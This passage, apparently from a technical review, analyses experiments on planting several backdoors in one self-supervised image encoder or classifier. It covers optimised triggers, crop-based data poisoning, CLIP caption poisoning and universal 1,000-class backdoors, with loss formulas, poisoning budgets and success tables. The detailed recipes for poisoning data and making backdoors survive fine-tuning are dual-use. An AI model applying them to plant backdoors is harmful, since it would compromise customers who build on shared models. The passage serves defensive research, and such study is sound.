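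There is still good reason to suspect that the pairs interfere with each other. When Jia and colleagues varied the size of the white square, the traffic-sign attack needed the full 10×10 square to succeed reliably on the CIFAR10 encoder, while a 3×3 square was enough for house numbers and a 5×5 square for STL10. The traffic-sign pair had the least margin, so it should weaken first if the pairs compete.

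Triggers could also compete mildly without crowding the feature space, because adding pairs shrinks each trigger's share of the matching loss while the clean loss keeps its full weight. If cutting the clean loss's weight to a third brought traffic-sign success back to about 98%, the encoder would have had room for all three targets, but Jia and colleagues don't report such a run. Their result is compatible with slight interference, but a single run with possibly different triggers is weak evidence for it.

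### How one pair can fail without the others

A pair can also fail for reasons unrelated to the other targets. Two of Jia and colleagues' three truck photographs failed as reference images, and the worse of them gave a success rate of 0.23%, far below the clean encoder's 10.38%. The trigger therefore probably had some effect in that encoder. It seems to have moved almost every picture, including real trucks, into some wrong class. Backdoored accuracy was between 75.6% and 76.2% with each of the three photographs, so it could not be used to tell which attack had worked.

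Checking that the classifier recognises each reference image matters more as the number of targets grows. Suppose it recognises each one with a probability of 76%, which is about its accuracy on ordinary STL10 pictures. An attacker who picks one image per target without checking would have all three targets working in 44% of cases and all five in 25%. The failures would look like a limit on how many backdoors one encoder can hold, although the same reference images would also fail if each target had its own encoder.

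Using several reference images per target largely removes the problem, as it did for the trucks. If each target has three independent reference images and one good one is always enough, the chance that all five targets work rises from 25% to 93%. Jia and colleagues assume in their main experiments that the classifier recognises the reference image, so their high multi-target rates apply to an attacker who has already chosen good reference images.

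The loss ablation is also less informative for several targets than for one, because Jia and colleagues ran it with one target only. Removing the reference loss weakened the attack on the truck class alone, but with several targets this loss also helps keep their feature vectors apart. The matching loss by itself is at its minimum even when all the reference images and triggered pictures share a single feature vector, which would be a complete collision. The clean loss works against such a collapse, but it is computed on CIFAR10 pictures, which include no traffic signs or house numbers. Removing the reference loss from a three-target encoder would show how much the separation depends on it.

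### Five targets with optimised triggers

Wang and colleagues designed their attack, TransTroj, to survive full fine-tuning, and it alters the trigger as well as the encoder. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture that changes no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each target class, the attacker downloads ten reference images and averages their feature vectors under the clean encoder $f$ to get a vector $r$. With shadow dataset $D_s$ and cosine similarity $s$, the attacker then looks for the pattern $e$ that solves

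$$\max_{e}\ \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s} s\big(f(x\oplus e),\,r\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert e\rVert_\infty\le 10$$

The encoder doesn't change at this stage. The pattern alone moves pictures part of the way towards, for example, the features of a Samoyed dog. The attacker then fixes the pattern and trains the altered encoder $f'$ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x\in D_s}\Big[s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,r\big)+\lambda\,s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

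with $\lambda = 10$. The left-hand term moves the triggered pictures the rest of the way, and the other term preserves the features of clean pictures. Because $r$ comes from the clean encoder and stays fixed, the targets of different triggers cannot drift towards each other during training.

Wang and colleagues argue that the optimised pattern makes the backdoor durable. Fine-tuning can erase the encoder's response to a white square because the square never occurs in the customer's training data, but training on real Samoyeds reinforces the response to a pattern that imitates them. Wang and colleagues also replaced the optimised pattern with a 50×50 patch, keeping everything else the same, and tested it on three datasets of everyday objects and animals. Success on the class "sunflower" fell from 100% to 68.84% on CIFAR-100, from 98.68% to 10.94% on Caltech 101 and from 98.79% to 6.29% on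 Caltech 256. TransTroj's multi-target results therefore may not hold for simple squares under the same fine-tuning.

To attack several targets, the attacker makes one pattern per target class and trains all of them into the same encoder. Each pattern depends only on the clean encoder and its own reference images, so adding a target doesn't change the other patterns. Wang and colleagues put five targets into one ResNet-18, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of five tasks for 20 epochs. For three of the five targets, they also report a single-target attack on the same class and task.

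| Task | Target | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy, five targets | Success, five targets | Success, single target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | leopard | 80.11% | 79.75% | 99.89% | 100.0% |
| Traffic signs | yield sign | 98.54% | 98.80% | 99.98% | no stated match |
| Caltech 101 | sunflower | 96.14% | 95.45% | 98.21% | 98.68% |
| Caltech 256 | dog | 82.03% | 81.04% | 99.27% | no stated match |
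| Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds) | Samoyed | 88.09% | 87.79% | 99.51% | 99.73% |

Their text puts the five-target success rates above 99%, but the table has 98.21% for the sunflower.

All three matched pairs do slightly worse in the five-target encoder, by 0.11, 0.47 and 0.22 points. These differences amount to about 11 of 10,000 pictures for the leopard and eight each for the sunflower and the Samoyed, whose test sets are smaller. Backdoored accuracy is also lower for all three, by about 0.3 to 0.6 points. Sharing the encoder may therefore slightly reduce performance. But if the direction were random, all three would fall one time in eight, and Wang and colleagues report no repeats of the five-target run.

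Any drop in attack success from going from one target to five is smaller than the differences due to fine-tuning time and target class. In the single-target sunflower attack on Caltech 101, success fell from 99.71% after the first epoch of fine-tuning to 98.68% after the twentieth. Single-target success on the same dataset was 98.68% for the sunflower, 98.21% for the kangaroo and 97.24% for the leopard.

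This comparison is cleaner than Jia and colleagues' because the trigger recipe, class and task all stay the same. But Wang and colleagues give no baseline success rates, so it is unclear how often the optimised pattern would fool a classifier built on the clean encoder. A pattern that already imitates the target class may depend only slightly on the altered weights, and five such backdoors could take up less of the network's capacity than five that use arbitrary squares.

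Wang and colleagues also don't test two targets in one classifier. With five triggers and five tasks, they report five of the 25 possible combinations. They could have tested harder cases with the same encoder. CIFAR-100, Caltech 101 and Caltech 256 all contain both leopards and sunflowers, so a classifier for any of these datasets could have shown whether each trigger produces only its own target. The dog and Samoyed triggers are an even better pair to examine because their targets have similar features. The Samoyed trigger might well produce "dog" on Caltech 256, and this cross-activation wouldn't lower any of the five figures in the table.

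Both multi-target experiments use a ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. TransTroj's was trained on ImageNet's labels rather than by self-supervision. ImageNet's classes include leopards and Samoyeds, so this network had already learned to separate two of the five targets from similar animals. An encoder trained without labels might give the attacker less distinct representations to target. Attack success also depends on the type of network. In single-target attacks on VGG-11, an older design, TransTroj's success rate was 91.47% on Caltech 256 and 93.95% on Caltech 101, while on a vision transformer it stayed above 99% on every task. Five targets in VGG-11 would have been a harder test than five in a network where a single target almost always works.

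### Invisible triggers and the supply of usable patterns

Most later attacks on self-supervised encoders try to hide the trigger. They are relevant to multi-target encoders mainly because they show which triggers an encoder can learn. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) uses a hidden text string as the trigger. A separate network writes the string into each picture as faint noise that differs from picture to picture. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents INACTIVE, which trains a network to make small changes to a picture's colours.

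GhostEncoder and INACTIVE both adopt Jia and colleagues' sum over several pairs of task and class, but their experiments attack one task and one class at a time. Their losses, as written, would not produce a multi-target encoder either, because the triggered image is not indexed by pair and so has to match every reference image at once. If two reference images have embeddings at right angles, the best compromise is 45° from each, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.71. An attacker would need a different hidden string for each target in GhostEncoder, or a different colour change for each in INACTIVE, and the encoder would have to learn to distinguish them.

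GhostEncoder's single-target results suggest that this would be difficult. With a CIFAR10 encoder, the attack success rate was 96.57% on STL10, 65.19% on traffic signs and 24.41% on house numbers, where the baseline was already 20.98%. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 81.84% to 64.92%. Wang, Yin and colleagues also trained a stronger noise-writing network for STL10 and a weaker one for the other two tasks, because no single strength suited all three. An encoder for all three tasks would have to respond to both kinds of noise.

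INACTIVE is much more effective, with success rates from 97.97% to 99.76% across six combinations of pretraining data and task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed it after finding that several invisible triggers from attacks on ordinary classifiers work poorly on pretrained encoders. When they used such triggers in Jia and colleagues' attack, success averaged 10.93% for a slight warping of the picture, and 25.90% and 21.46% for two photo filters. Their explanation is that contrastive learning trains an encoder to ignore small changes of colour and shape. If a trigger resembles one of the random alterations from pretraining, the encoder gives the triggered picture almost the same features as the clean one. A frequency-based pattern from an earlier poisoning attack on self-supervised encoders also averaged only 29.32%.

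They also prove that a "perfectly trained" encoder, which gives identical features to all altered copies of a picture, cannot carry a backdoor whose trigger is one of those alterations. The proof follows almost immediately from the definition, and it doesn't rule out an attack that changes the weights enough to break this invariance. The frequency-based pattern did reach 97.95% on traffic signs with a CIFAR10 encoder. Still, the experiments suggest that an attacker who wants many targets needs many patterns that differ from one another and from the changes the encoder has learned to ignore. The geometry of the feature space doesn't account for this practical limit. Bold squares in different places easily meet the condition, but there may be fewer usable faint colour shifts, and neither paper tests how many an encoder can separate.

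### Larger encoders and CLIP

Jia and colleagues also attacked two encoders that other organisations had released, using one target per altered encoder. On Google's ImageNet encoder, the attack success rate was 98.93% for traffic signs, 99.99% for STL10 and 99.93% for house numbers. On CLIP with added layers, the rates for the same datasets were 99.33%, 99.81% and 99.99%. Success was at least 99.82% on CLIP's zero-shot classifiers, even though the attacker never changed the text encoder that defines their classes. The attack reduced zero-shot accuracy on STL10 by 1.8 points, from 94.60% to 92.80%. This loss from one target is larger than any in the three-target tests on the small encoder, possibly because a zero-shot classifier has no added layers that could adapt to shifted features.

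Later work repeats the single-target result on CLIP. TransTroj reached success rates between 98.85% and 100% on three tasks, whether the customer used zero-shot matching, added layers or full fine-tuning. However, Wang, Liu and colleagues report its five-target test only for ResNet-18. The supplement to *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* gives one CLIP result for INACTIVE, a success rate of 99.95%.

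In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) insert a small trigger that looks like a QR code into 1,500 of 500,000 image–caption pairs and continue CLIP's training on the mixture. In one version, the attacker also controls that training and adds losses that protect the backdoor against later fine-tuning. The target is "banana", and zero-shot success on ImageNet is 99.99%. When they trained a linear classifier on the frozen features, success was 87.43% on ImageNet and 47.80% on CIFAR10. They name both "banana" and "dog" as targets for these linear classifiers, and CIFAR10 has a dog class but no banana class. The result cannot count as a two-target test because they don't say whether one encoder carried both backdoors or each had its own.

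Liang and colleagues also applied Jia and colleagues' attack to CLIP. Its success rate on ImageNet was 88.97% with zero-shot matching but only 1.38% with a linear classifier. Jia and colleagues reached more than 99% with added layers on tasks of 10 and 43 classes. The two experiments differ in their targets and tasks, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave each class a smaller region of the feature space. A single backdoor in CLIP can therefore work almost every time against one customer and almost never against another. None of these results gives a success rate for two or more targets shown to share one CLIP encoder, so they leave CLIP's capacity for multiple targets untested.

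## Experiments that poison the pretraining data

In the attacks studied by Jia and colleagues and by Wang, Liu and colleagues, the attacker could retrain the encoder itself. An attacker who can only post poisoned pictures online has much less control and doesn't know the training method or its settings. The provider unknowingly plants the backdoors during ordinary pretraining. Several triggers can still share an encoder. In two tests with four targets, the lower attack success rate was 92.7%.

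### How random cropping ties a trigger to a class

In contrastive learning, two random crops of one picture form a matching pair. Suppose an attacker posts pictures with a stop sign on one side and a white square on the other. Whenever one crop contains only the sign and the other only the square, the provider's training moves the square's features closer to the sign's.

Zhang and colleagues built their attack, CorruptEncoder, on this effect. They cut the target object out of a reference photograph and paste it, together with the trigger, onto an unrelated background. For a crop of size $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that it falls entirely inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that it contains the whole trigger and none of the object. If all sizes up to a maximum $S$ are equally likely, the probability of a useful pair of crops is

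$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

They choose the layout that makes $p$ as large as possible, but useful pairs remain rare. For a square object and a trigger one fifth as wide, the formula gives about 2.2%, or 4.5% counting both orders of the two crops. Zhang and colleagues use 200 passes through the data, over which each poisoned picture would yield about nine useful pairs. Each picture carries only one trigger, so an attacker who adds targets must either add pictures or use fewer for each target.

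The crops have to separate the trigger from the object. SSL-Backdoor, an earlier attack, pastes the trigger onto pictures of the target class, so both crops often show that class and the encoder has little reason to learn the trigger. With the African hunting dog as the target, it succeeded 14.3% of the time, compared with 89.9% for CorruptEncoder, although it used hundreds of reference pictures and CorruptEncoder used three. (Localized cropping, a defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, takes both crops from neighbouring regions so that they rarely separate the two.)

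The attack also works better when the object is cut out of its reference photograph. When Zhang and colleagues pasted in whole photographs instead, average success on four classes fell from 87.9% to 42.7%, and success on the Rottweiler class fell from 90.6% to 7.3%. A crop of a whole photograph may show only the grass around the dog, and training then associates the trigger with grass.

### Three classes and three tasks at once

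Zhang and colleagues pretrain a ResNet-18 on about 130,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, of which 650 are poisoned. Their default training method is MoCo-v2, a form of contrastive learning that takes its negatives from a stored queue of earlier feature vectors. The trigger is a 40×40-pixel patch of random colours. They then freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier for each task. With one target per encoder, they obtained these results, with success rates averaged over three runs:

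| Downstream task | Target class | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Baseline success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100-A (same 100 classes as pretraining) | Greater Swiss Mountain Dog | 69.3% | 69.6% | 0.4% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet100-B (100 other classes) | African hunting dog | 60.8% | 61.2% | 0.4% | 89.9% |
| Pets | Havanese | 55.8% | 56.9% | 1.5% | 72.1% |
| Flowers | lotus | 70.8% | 69.7% | 0% | 89.0% |

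They next attacked three target classes in one downstream task, first separately and then all together, with a different trigger for each. They made the same comparison for three downstream tasks with one target class each. In both of these fully multi-target arrangements, they conclude from a chart of the success rates that the attack can hit all three targets simultaneously. This supports the claim that the triggers can coexist, but the text doesn't quantify any loss from combining them.

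Three of the four default targets are kinds of dog, so any three of these tasks include at least two dog targets. This makes cross-activation more likely, as with TransTroj's dog and Samoyed targets. For example, the hunting-dog trigger might well make the pets classifier predict a dog breed, possibly the Havanese.

By contrast, the single hunting-dog trigger, which reached about 90% success on three tasks, targets one class that occurs in all three. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.4 points on any of them. The encoder learns the same association from every poisoned picture, so attacking another task that includes the class requires no extra poisoning. An attacker who can place only a few pictures may do better with one common class than with several triggers.

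### From two targets to four

Noisy Alignment, an attack by Chen, Gui and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on the number of targets. Each poisoned image places a reference photograph beside an unrelated picture with the trigger. When training matches a crop from one half with a crop from the other, the encoder learns to ignore the unrelated content. This approximates the compression that an attacker who controls training can achieve.

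For the multi-target tests, Chen, Gui and colleagues pretrain with SimSiam on 100 ImageNet classes and give each target its own coloured patch. SimSiam uses matching pairs but no negatives, so its loss never directly pushes two triggers apart. All the targets belong to the same 100-class task, and one classifier has to separate them. The accuracy column gives the poisoned encoder's accuracy on ordinary pictures, or "clean accuracy". The top row shows their single-target attack, also trained with SimSiam.

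| Number of targets | Target classes | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single-target attack | 66.5% | 97.1% |
| 2 | Shih-Tzu, ski mask | 66.2% | 97.4% |
| 2 | carbonara, mixing bowl | 66.4% | 98.3% |
| 3 | honeycomb, little blue heron, coyote | 65.7% | 96.7% |
| 3 | tripod, ski mask, Chesapeake Bay retriever | 65.9% | 96.5% |
| 4 | pickup truck, Chihuahua, vacuum, bookcase | 65.6% | 94.3% |
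| 4 | throne, pedestal, pickup truck, borzoi | 65.9% | 92.7% |

The average failure rate rises from about 2% with two targets to 6.5% with four. Both two-target sets fail less often than both three-target sets, which fail less often than both four-target sets. If the number of targets made no difference and the six results were independent, they would fall into this order only one time in 90. Differences in class difficulty would normally add noise to the comparison rather than a steady rise in failures, because four classes are no more likely than two to be hard on average.

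However, the two four-target sets are not independent, because both contain the pickup truck and none of the smaller sets does. If the success rate is a plain average over the targets and the other three classes in each set had succeeded 97% of the time, the pickup truck's rates would have been about 86% and 80%. One difficult class could explain the entire drop. Such a difference between classes is plausible, since success ranged from 83.4% to 99.4% in Zhang and colleagues' single-target attacks on seven classes. Chen, Gui and colleagues blame shared capacity, but a single-target attack on the pickup truck would be the obvious check to make before accepting that explanation.

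The averages also don't show whether the triggers work equally well. A rate of 92.7% over four targets could mean that each trigger succeeds about 93% of the time, or that three always succeed and one succeeds 71% of the time. The averages do limit cross-activation, since on average at most 7.3% of triggered pictures can have been classified as another trigger's target. The true share is probably smaller, because the classifier could also have assigned those pictures to any of 96 other classes.

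SimSiam is also the training method on which Noisy Alignment works best. With one target, the attack's success rate on the same dataset was 84.8% for MoCo-v2, 71.4% for BYOL (another method without negatives) and 64.8% for SimCLR. An attacker who poisons data cannot choose the provider's training method, so the four-target figures are closer to a favourable case than a typical one.

### The poison budget

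Adding targets can reduce success even if the triggers don't interfere with one another. Suppose an attacker can place 650 poisoned pictures. With one target, all of them teach the same trigger, and the cropping formula gives about 5,800 useful pairs over 200 passes. With three targets, each trigger gets about 217 pictures and 1,900 useful pairs, so success could drop because each trigger has fewer examples. Giving each target its own 650 pictures would rule out this explanation, but the attacker would have to place 1,950 pictures in total.

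Chen, Gui and colleagues set the poisoning ratio at 50% per class. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training pictures, so each target gets about 650 poisoned pictures, the same number they use for a single target. Four targets would take about 2,600 pictures, or 2% of the dataset. The decline in their results therefore cannot be explained by fewer poisoned pictures per target, although the larger total might contribute to it. Their attack also uses as many reference photographs as poisoned pictures, so it would need about 2,600 photographs of the four target classes, compared with twelve for CorruptEncoder.

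Zhang and colleagues don't state how many poisoned pictures they used in their joint attacks. Their default is 650 in total, and their procedure picks a reference object at random for each picture, so each of three targets would get roughly 217. If they kept that default, all three attacks worked with about a third of the usual number of pictures, which is stronger evidence that backdoors can coexist than success with 650 pictures each would be.

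Whether 217 pictures are enough depends on the attack. In an improved version, CorruptEncoder+, Zhang and colleagues replace some of the trigger pictures with "support" pictures that pair two photographs of the target class and contain no trigger. These pull the reference object towards the rest of its class, so that later classifiers are more likely to recognise it. The total stays at 650, and the target is the Havanese in the pets task:

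| Pictures with the trigger | Support pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 650 | 0 | 72.1% |
| 520 | 130 | 93.6% |
| 390 | 260 | 94.3% |
| 260 | 390 | 88.4% |

The attack did better with 260 trigger pictures and support than with 650 and no support. A poorly recognised reference object, rather than a lack of trigger pictures, had apparently limited the pets attack, as with Jia and colleagues' bad truck photographs. Noisy Alignment may be more sensitive to the number of poisoned pictures. Chen, Gui and colleagues report only that its single-target success is above 50% when 0.2% of the dataset, or about 260 pictures, is poisoned. A researcher could separate the two causes in a three-target attack by comparing it with single-target attacks that use 217 pictures each.

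### The same question without triggers

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) tests the budget more directly, with an attack that plants no backdoor. The attacker wants a few chosen pictures to be misclassified without altering them. For example, a face-mask detector might be made to misread one photograph of a person without a mask. The attacker places that photograph beside pictures of the target class in combined images, and training on random crops of these images teaches the encoder to represent the two similarly.

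Liu and colleagues attacked one chosen picture in each of three tasks, first with a separate encoder for each task and then with one encoder for all three. They repeated each experiment ten times with new pictures.

| Pretraining data | Task | Success, attacked separately | Success, attacked together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 80% | 80% |
| CIFAR10 | face masks | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR10 | satellite photographs | 50% | 50% |
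| Tiny-ImageNet | STL10 | 70% | 60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | face masks | 100% | 100% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | satellite photographs | 40% | 40% |

The only difference is one trial in ten. The poisoning rate for each task was 1% in both cases, so on CIFAR10 the joint attack used about 1,500 poisoned images instead of 500. When Liu and colleagues held the total poisoning rate at 1%, success fell. They conclude that success depends on the poisoning rate per task. This result is consistent with a shortage of poisoned examples, but ten trials per setting are too few to detect a small amount of interference.

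PoisonedEncoder changes the features of particular pictures, and the attacker cannot transfer the effect to a new picture by adding a patch. Because the attack has no trigger, it falls outside all four arrangements, and the result doesn't show how many triggers an encoder can hold. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) nevertheless lists PoisonedEncoder among backdoor attacks on contrastive learning, and Zhang and colleagues include it in their comparison of trigger-based attacks, where it succeeds 53.2% of the time on the hunting dog.

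### Longer training, larger datasets and captions

Poisoned backdoors can weaken while the provider is still training. Chen, Gui and colleagues repeated CorruptEncoder+ on the same 100 pretraining classes and measured attack success after 300 passes. Success was 55.1% with MoCo-v2 and between 20.4% and 42.1% with three other methods, far below the 96.2% that Zhang and colleagues report for the basic attack after 200 passes of MoCo-v2. With MoCo-v2 and BYOL, success in the repeat runs reached 60–80% within the first 50 to 100 passes and then often declined. Chen, Gui and colleagues suspect that later training spreads the features out and weakens the link between trigger and reference. Several triggers in one encoder might fade at different speeds, so the number of working targets could depend on when the provider stops training.

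CorruptEncoder's single-target attack was also less successful on the larger dataset, at 74.9% on the full ImageNet compared with 89.9% on the 100-class subset, with 0.5% of the pictures poisoned in both cases. At that poisoning rate, each additional target would require more than 6,000 poisoned pictures on the full ImageNet.

Encoders trained on captions, such as CLIP, are easier to poison because the attacker can name the target class in the text. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 500 of 500,000 image–caption pairs. Half of the poisoned pairs showed the trigger and half showed the target object, all with captions naming the target class. Attacking one class at a time, they reached success rates of 97.7% for street signs, 96.6% for ski masks and 89% for lorikeets, but only 60.9% for Komondors and 57% for Rottweilers. An earlier attack that used only the trigger pictures had almost no success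 on the lorikeet and the two dogs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pretraining pairs about those three classes. If an attacker planted all five triggers in one encoder, the dog triggers would probably be the weakest even if the triggers didn't interfere with each other.

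## Experiments with very many targets

The encoders in the preceding experiments had two to five targets, and the attacker chose them all before training. Other attacks cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, or let the attacker choose a target after the victim's system is in use. Most of them attack classifiers trained with labels, so they are better evidence of what a network can learn than of what an attacker could plant in a self-supervised encoder.

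### A trigger made from any picture

In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019) train an encoder, made of the convolutional layers of an ImageNet classifier, together with a generator that turns a picture into a small patch. The attacker publishes the encoder and keeps the generator.

Suppose a customer builds an animal classifier on this encoder, and the attacker wants it to mistake a water ouzel, a bird, for a guinea pig. The attacker feeds a photograph of a guinea pig into the generator, where a ResNet50 turns it into a feature vector and further layers turn that vector into a patch. The attacker pastes the patch anywhere on the bird picture, and the encoder should then respond as if the whole picture showed the guinea pig. To switch to another target, the attacker only needs another photograph and doesn't have to change the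 published encoder.

Let $F$ be the clean encoder, $F'$ the altered one and $C$ the classification layers on top. For a source picture $X$ and a target picture $X'$, the attacker wants

$$C(F'(X)) = C(F(X)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C\big(F'(X\oplus G(X'))\big) = C(F(X'))$$

where $G(X')$ is the patch that the generator makes from the target picture. Both equations should hold for any layers a customer might add, but the attacker doesn't know those layers. Ji, Liu and colleagues therefore train with the original ImageNet layers, which they hold fixed, and with the ImageNet labels $Y$ and $Y'$ of the two pictures. They minimise

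$$(1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(C(F'(X)),\,Y\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(C(F'(X\oplus G(X'))),\,Y'\big)$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong classification, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the attack. They draw the two pictures independently from the whole dataset and paste the patch in a random place. This pushes the encoder towards reading patches in general instead of memorising a fixed list.

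They tested the attack on three networks, with random target pictures from all 1,000 classes:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | Target among the top five answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.37% | 72.38% | 50.27% | 75.87% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 73.88% | 37.55% | 65.34% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.81% | 69.32% | 31.04% | 57.64% |

The accuracy losses are 0.99, 2.27 and 2.49 points. (For MobileNet-V2, the text of the paper gives a loss of 2.65 points and a success rate of 30.25%.) Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the attacker has considerable control over the answer, but much less than with a few fixed targets, where success rates are above 90%.

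Part of the gap comes from the target pictures. Ji, Liu and colleagues argue that success cannot exceed the network's ordinary accuracy, because a network that fails to recognise the guinea pig cannot respond as if shown one. This limit isn't strict, since the generator has its own ResNet50, which may recognise pictures that VGG16 gets wrong. But random target pictures include unclear ones, so an attacker who picked a clear photograph would probably do better than these averages. The choice of reference image also mattered in Jia and colleagues' attack.

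### Targets in a task the attacker did not know

Ji, Liu and colleagues then tested the altered VGG16 encoder on a new task, classifying five kinds of flower. They froze the encoder, trained a new classification layer on 80% of the photographs and took source and target pictures from the rest, always from different classes. Accuracy was 91.56%, compared with 91.70% for the clean encoder. The patches produced the target class in 38.15% of cases, compared with 3.14% for the clean encoder. The attacker's training had not used this task or its labels, so what the encoder learned from ImageNet extends to other tasks to some degree.

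But the comparison with 3.14% probably exaggerates the attacker's control. The patch had little effect on the clean classifier, which still predicted the correct flower in 87.24% of cases. If the patch only disrupted the altered encoder's features, and the classifier's predictions were then random, it would predict the target flower 20% of the time, or 25% if it never predicted the correct one. Ji, Liu and colleagues don't report which flowers the classifier predicted when the attack failed, so it is unclear how much of the 38.15% comes from the choice of target picture and how much from general disruption. A table of intended against predicted flowers would separate the two.

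The same doubt is stronger after full fine-tuning. When Ji, Liu and colleagues trained the encoder together with the new layer, accuracy rose to 95.24% and attack success fell to 18.20%. They gave a range of 17% to 29% for attack success at the learning rate with the best accuracy. The patch still caused errors, but at 18% success the attacker may no longer have been able to choose which flower the classifier predicted.

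### Whether spare capacity sets the limit

Ji, Liu and colleagues explain the differences between the three networks by size. In their view, a large network such as VGG16 has redundant weights that can learn the attack without harming ordinary accuracy, while smaller ones have less room. Chen, Gui and colleagues gave a similar reason for their lower success with four targets. The order of the three networks fits this explanation only if the count includes weights that the attacker never changed:

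| Network | All weights | Weights the attacker trained | Features passed to the classifier | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 14.7 million | 25,088 | 50.27% |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 23.5 million | 2,048 | 37.55% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3.5 million | 2.2 million | 1,280 | 31.04% |

Ji, Liu and colleagues held VGG16's fully connected layers fixed, which contain about nine tenths of its weights. They trained fewer weights in VGG16 than in ResNet50, yet the attack worked better on VGG16 and reduced its accuracy less.

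The networks with more features did have higher success rates. VGG16 passes on separate features for 49 regions of the picture, whereas ResNet50 and MobileNet-V2 average theirs over the whole picture, which may dilute the effect of a small patch. But with only three networks, many other differences could produce the same order. In the final phase of training, $\alpha$ was also five times larger for MobileNet-V2 than for the other two, which should have favoured the attack over accuracy. MobileNet-V2 still had the lowest success rate, so it was probably harder to attack, but its accuracy loss can't be compared with the others.

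A better test changes the size of a network within one family. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, made a faint trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and put them into the labelled training data of three networks:

| Poisoned pictures per class | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.0% | 79.35% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 85.8% | 90.66% | 57.72% |
| 8 | 93.8% | 93.75% | 75.37% |

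The larger ResNet learned more from two or five pictures per class, but its advantage disappeared at eight. Size therefore seems to have helped the network learn triggers from few examples, and there is no sign that ResNet-18 lacked the capacity for 1,000 of them. The vision transformer did much worse, but this was not a fair test of its capacity because Lin and colleagues had designed the triggers with a ResNet-18.

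Single-target experiments also suggest that model size affects vulnerability but does not fully explain it. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) is the most relevant, because it covers training on images and captions and deliberately varies model size. Larger models, up to 30 million parameters, were easier to poison. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), the small NasNet-Mobile was by far the most resistant network on a flower dataset, but on CIFAR10 both it and the full-size NasNet were slightly more resistant than the other networks. *SoK* (2023) attributes VGG-19's vulnerability to its large capacity. However, it also reports that AlexNet resisted most attacks despite having very similar fully connected layers, and suggests that the position of AlexNet's dropout layers (which switch off random neurons during training)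 may be one reason.

None of these three studies varies the number of targets. Spare capacity may well affect how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor. But to show that it limits the number of targets, an experiment would have to add targets to networks of several sizes from one family, with the same number of examples for each target.

### A code for every class

Schneider and colleagues poison a classifier's labelled training data to plant a universal backdoor, which covers every class with triggers built from 30 yes-or-no features. They find these features by running 25 pictures of each class through another pretrained network and compressing the results to the 30 numbers that best separate the classes. For each class, a number becomes 1 if the class's average is above the centre of all the class averages, and 0 otherwise. The trigger displays these 30 bits as a grid of black and white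 squares in the top left corner, covering 3.8% of the picture. The attacker pastes each class's grid onto a few random pictures and labels them as that class.

Similar classes get similar codes. The grids for two breeds of terrier might differ in only a few squares, so a poisoned picture for one breed also teaches the network most of the other's trigger. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class a grid of random colours, which has no such relation to the others. They trained a ResNet-18 on each version:

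| Poisoned pictures | Per class | Share of training data | Success, coded grids | Success, random grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.16% | 80.1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.39% | 95.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 0.62% | 95.7% | 100% |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 68.89% and 69.43% in all six cases, compared with 68.49% for a clean network, so even 1,000 unrelated triggers did not visibly reduce it. The random grids worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. The network learned them only late in training, after about 70 passes, when it had begun to overfit, whereas it learned the coded grids gradually from the start. A developer who stops training early could therefore prevent the random-grid attack by accident.

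To measure how much poisoning some classes strengthens the attack on others, Schneider and colleagues placed a single poisoned picture in each of 100 classes and varied the poisoning in the other 900. Success on the 100 classes rose from almost nothing to more than 70%. The effect does not require poisoning many other classes. With 4,600 poisoned pictures in total, success was 72.77% when the rest were spread over 900 classes and 67.72% when they were concentrated in 100. Random grids showed no such effect.

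The averages hide failures for individual classes. With 2,000 poisoned pictures, the median class had a success rate of 98%, but at least one class had 0%. Some classes also share a code, which explains why adding poisoned pictures doesn't bring the coded grids to 100%. Classes with the same code have the same trigger. Since a picture receives only one label, their success rates add up to at most 100%. An average of 95.7% over 1,000 classes therefore requires at least 957 different codes.

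Schneider and colleagues also trained a larger network, ResNet-101, on datasets with more classes, always with 12,000 poisoned pictures:

| Classes | Poisoned pictures per class | Success, coded grids | Success, random grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| 4,000 | 3 | 91.75% | 0.03% |
| 6,000 | 2 | 47.31% | 0.02% |

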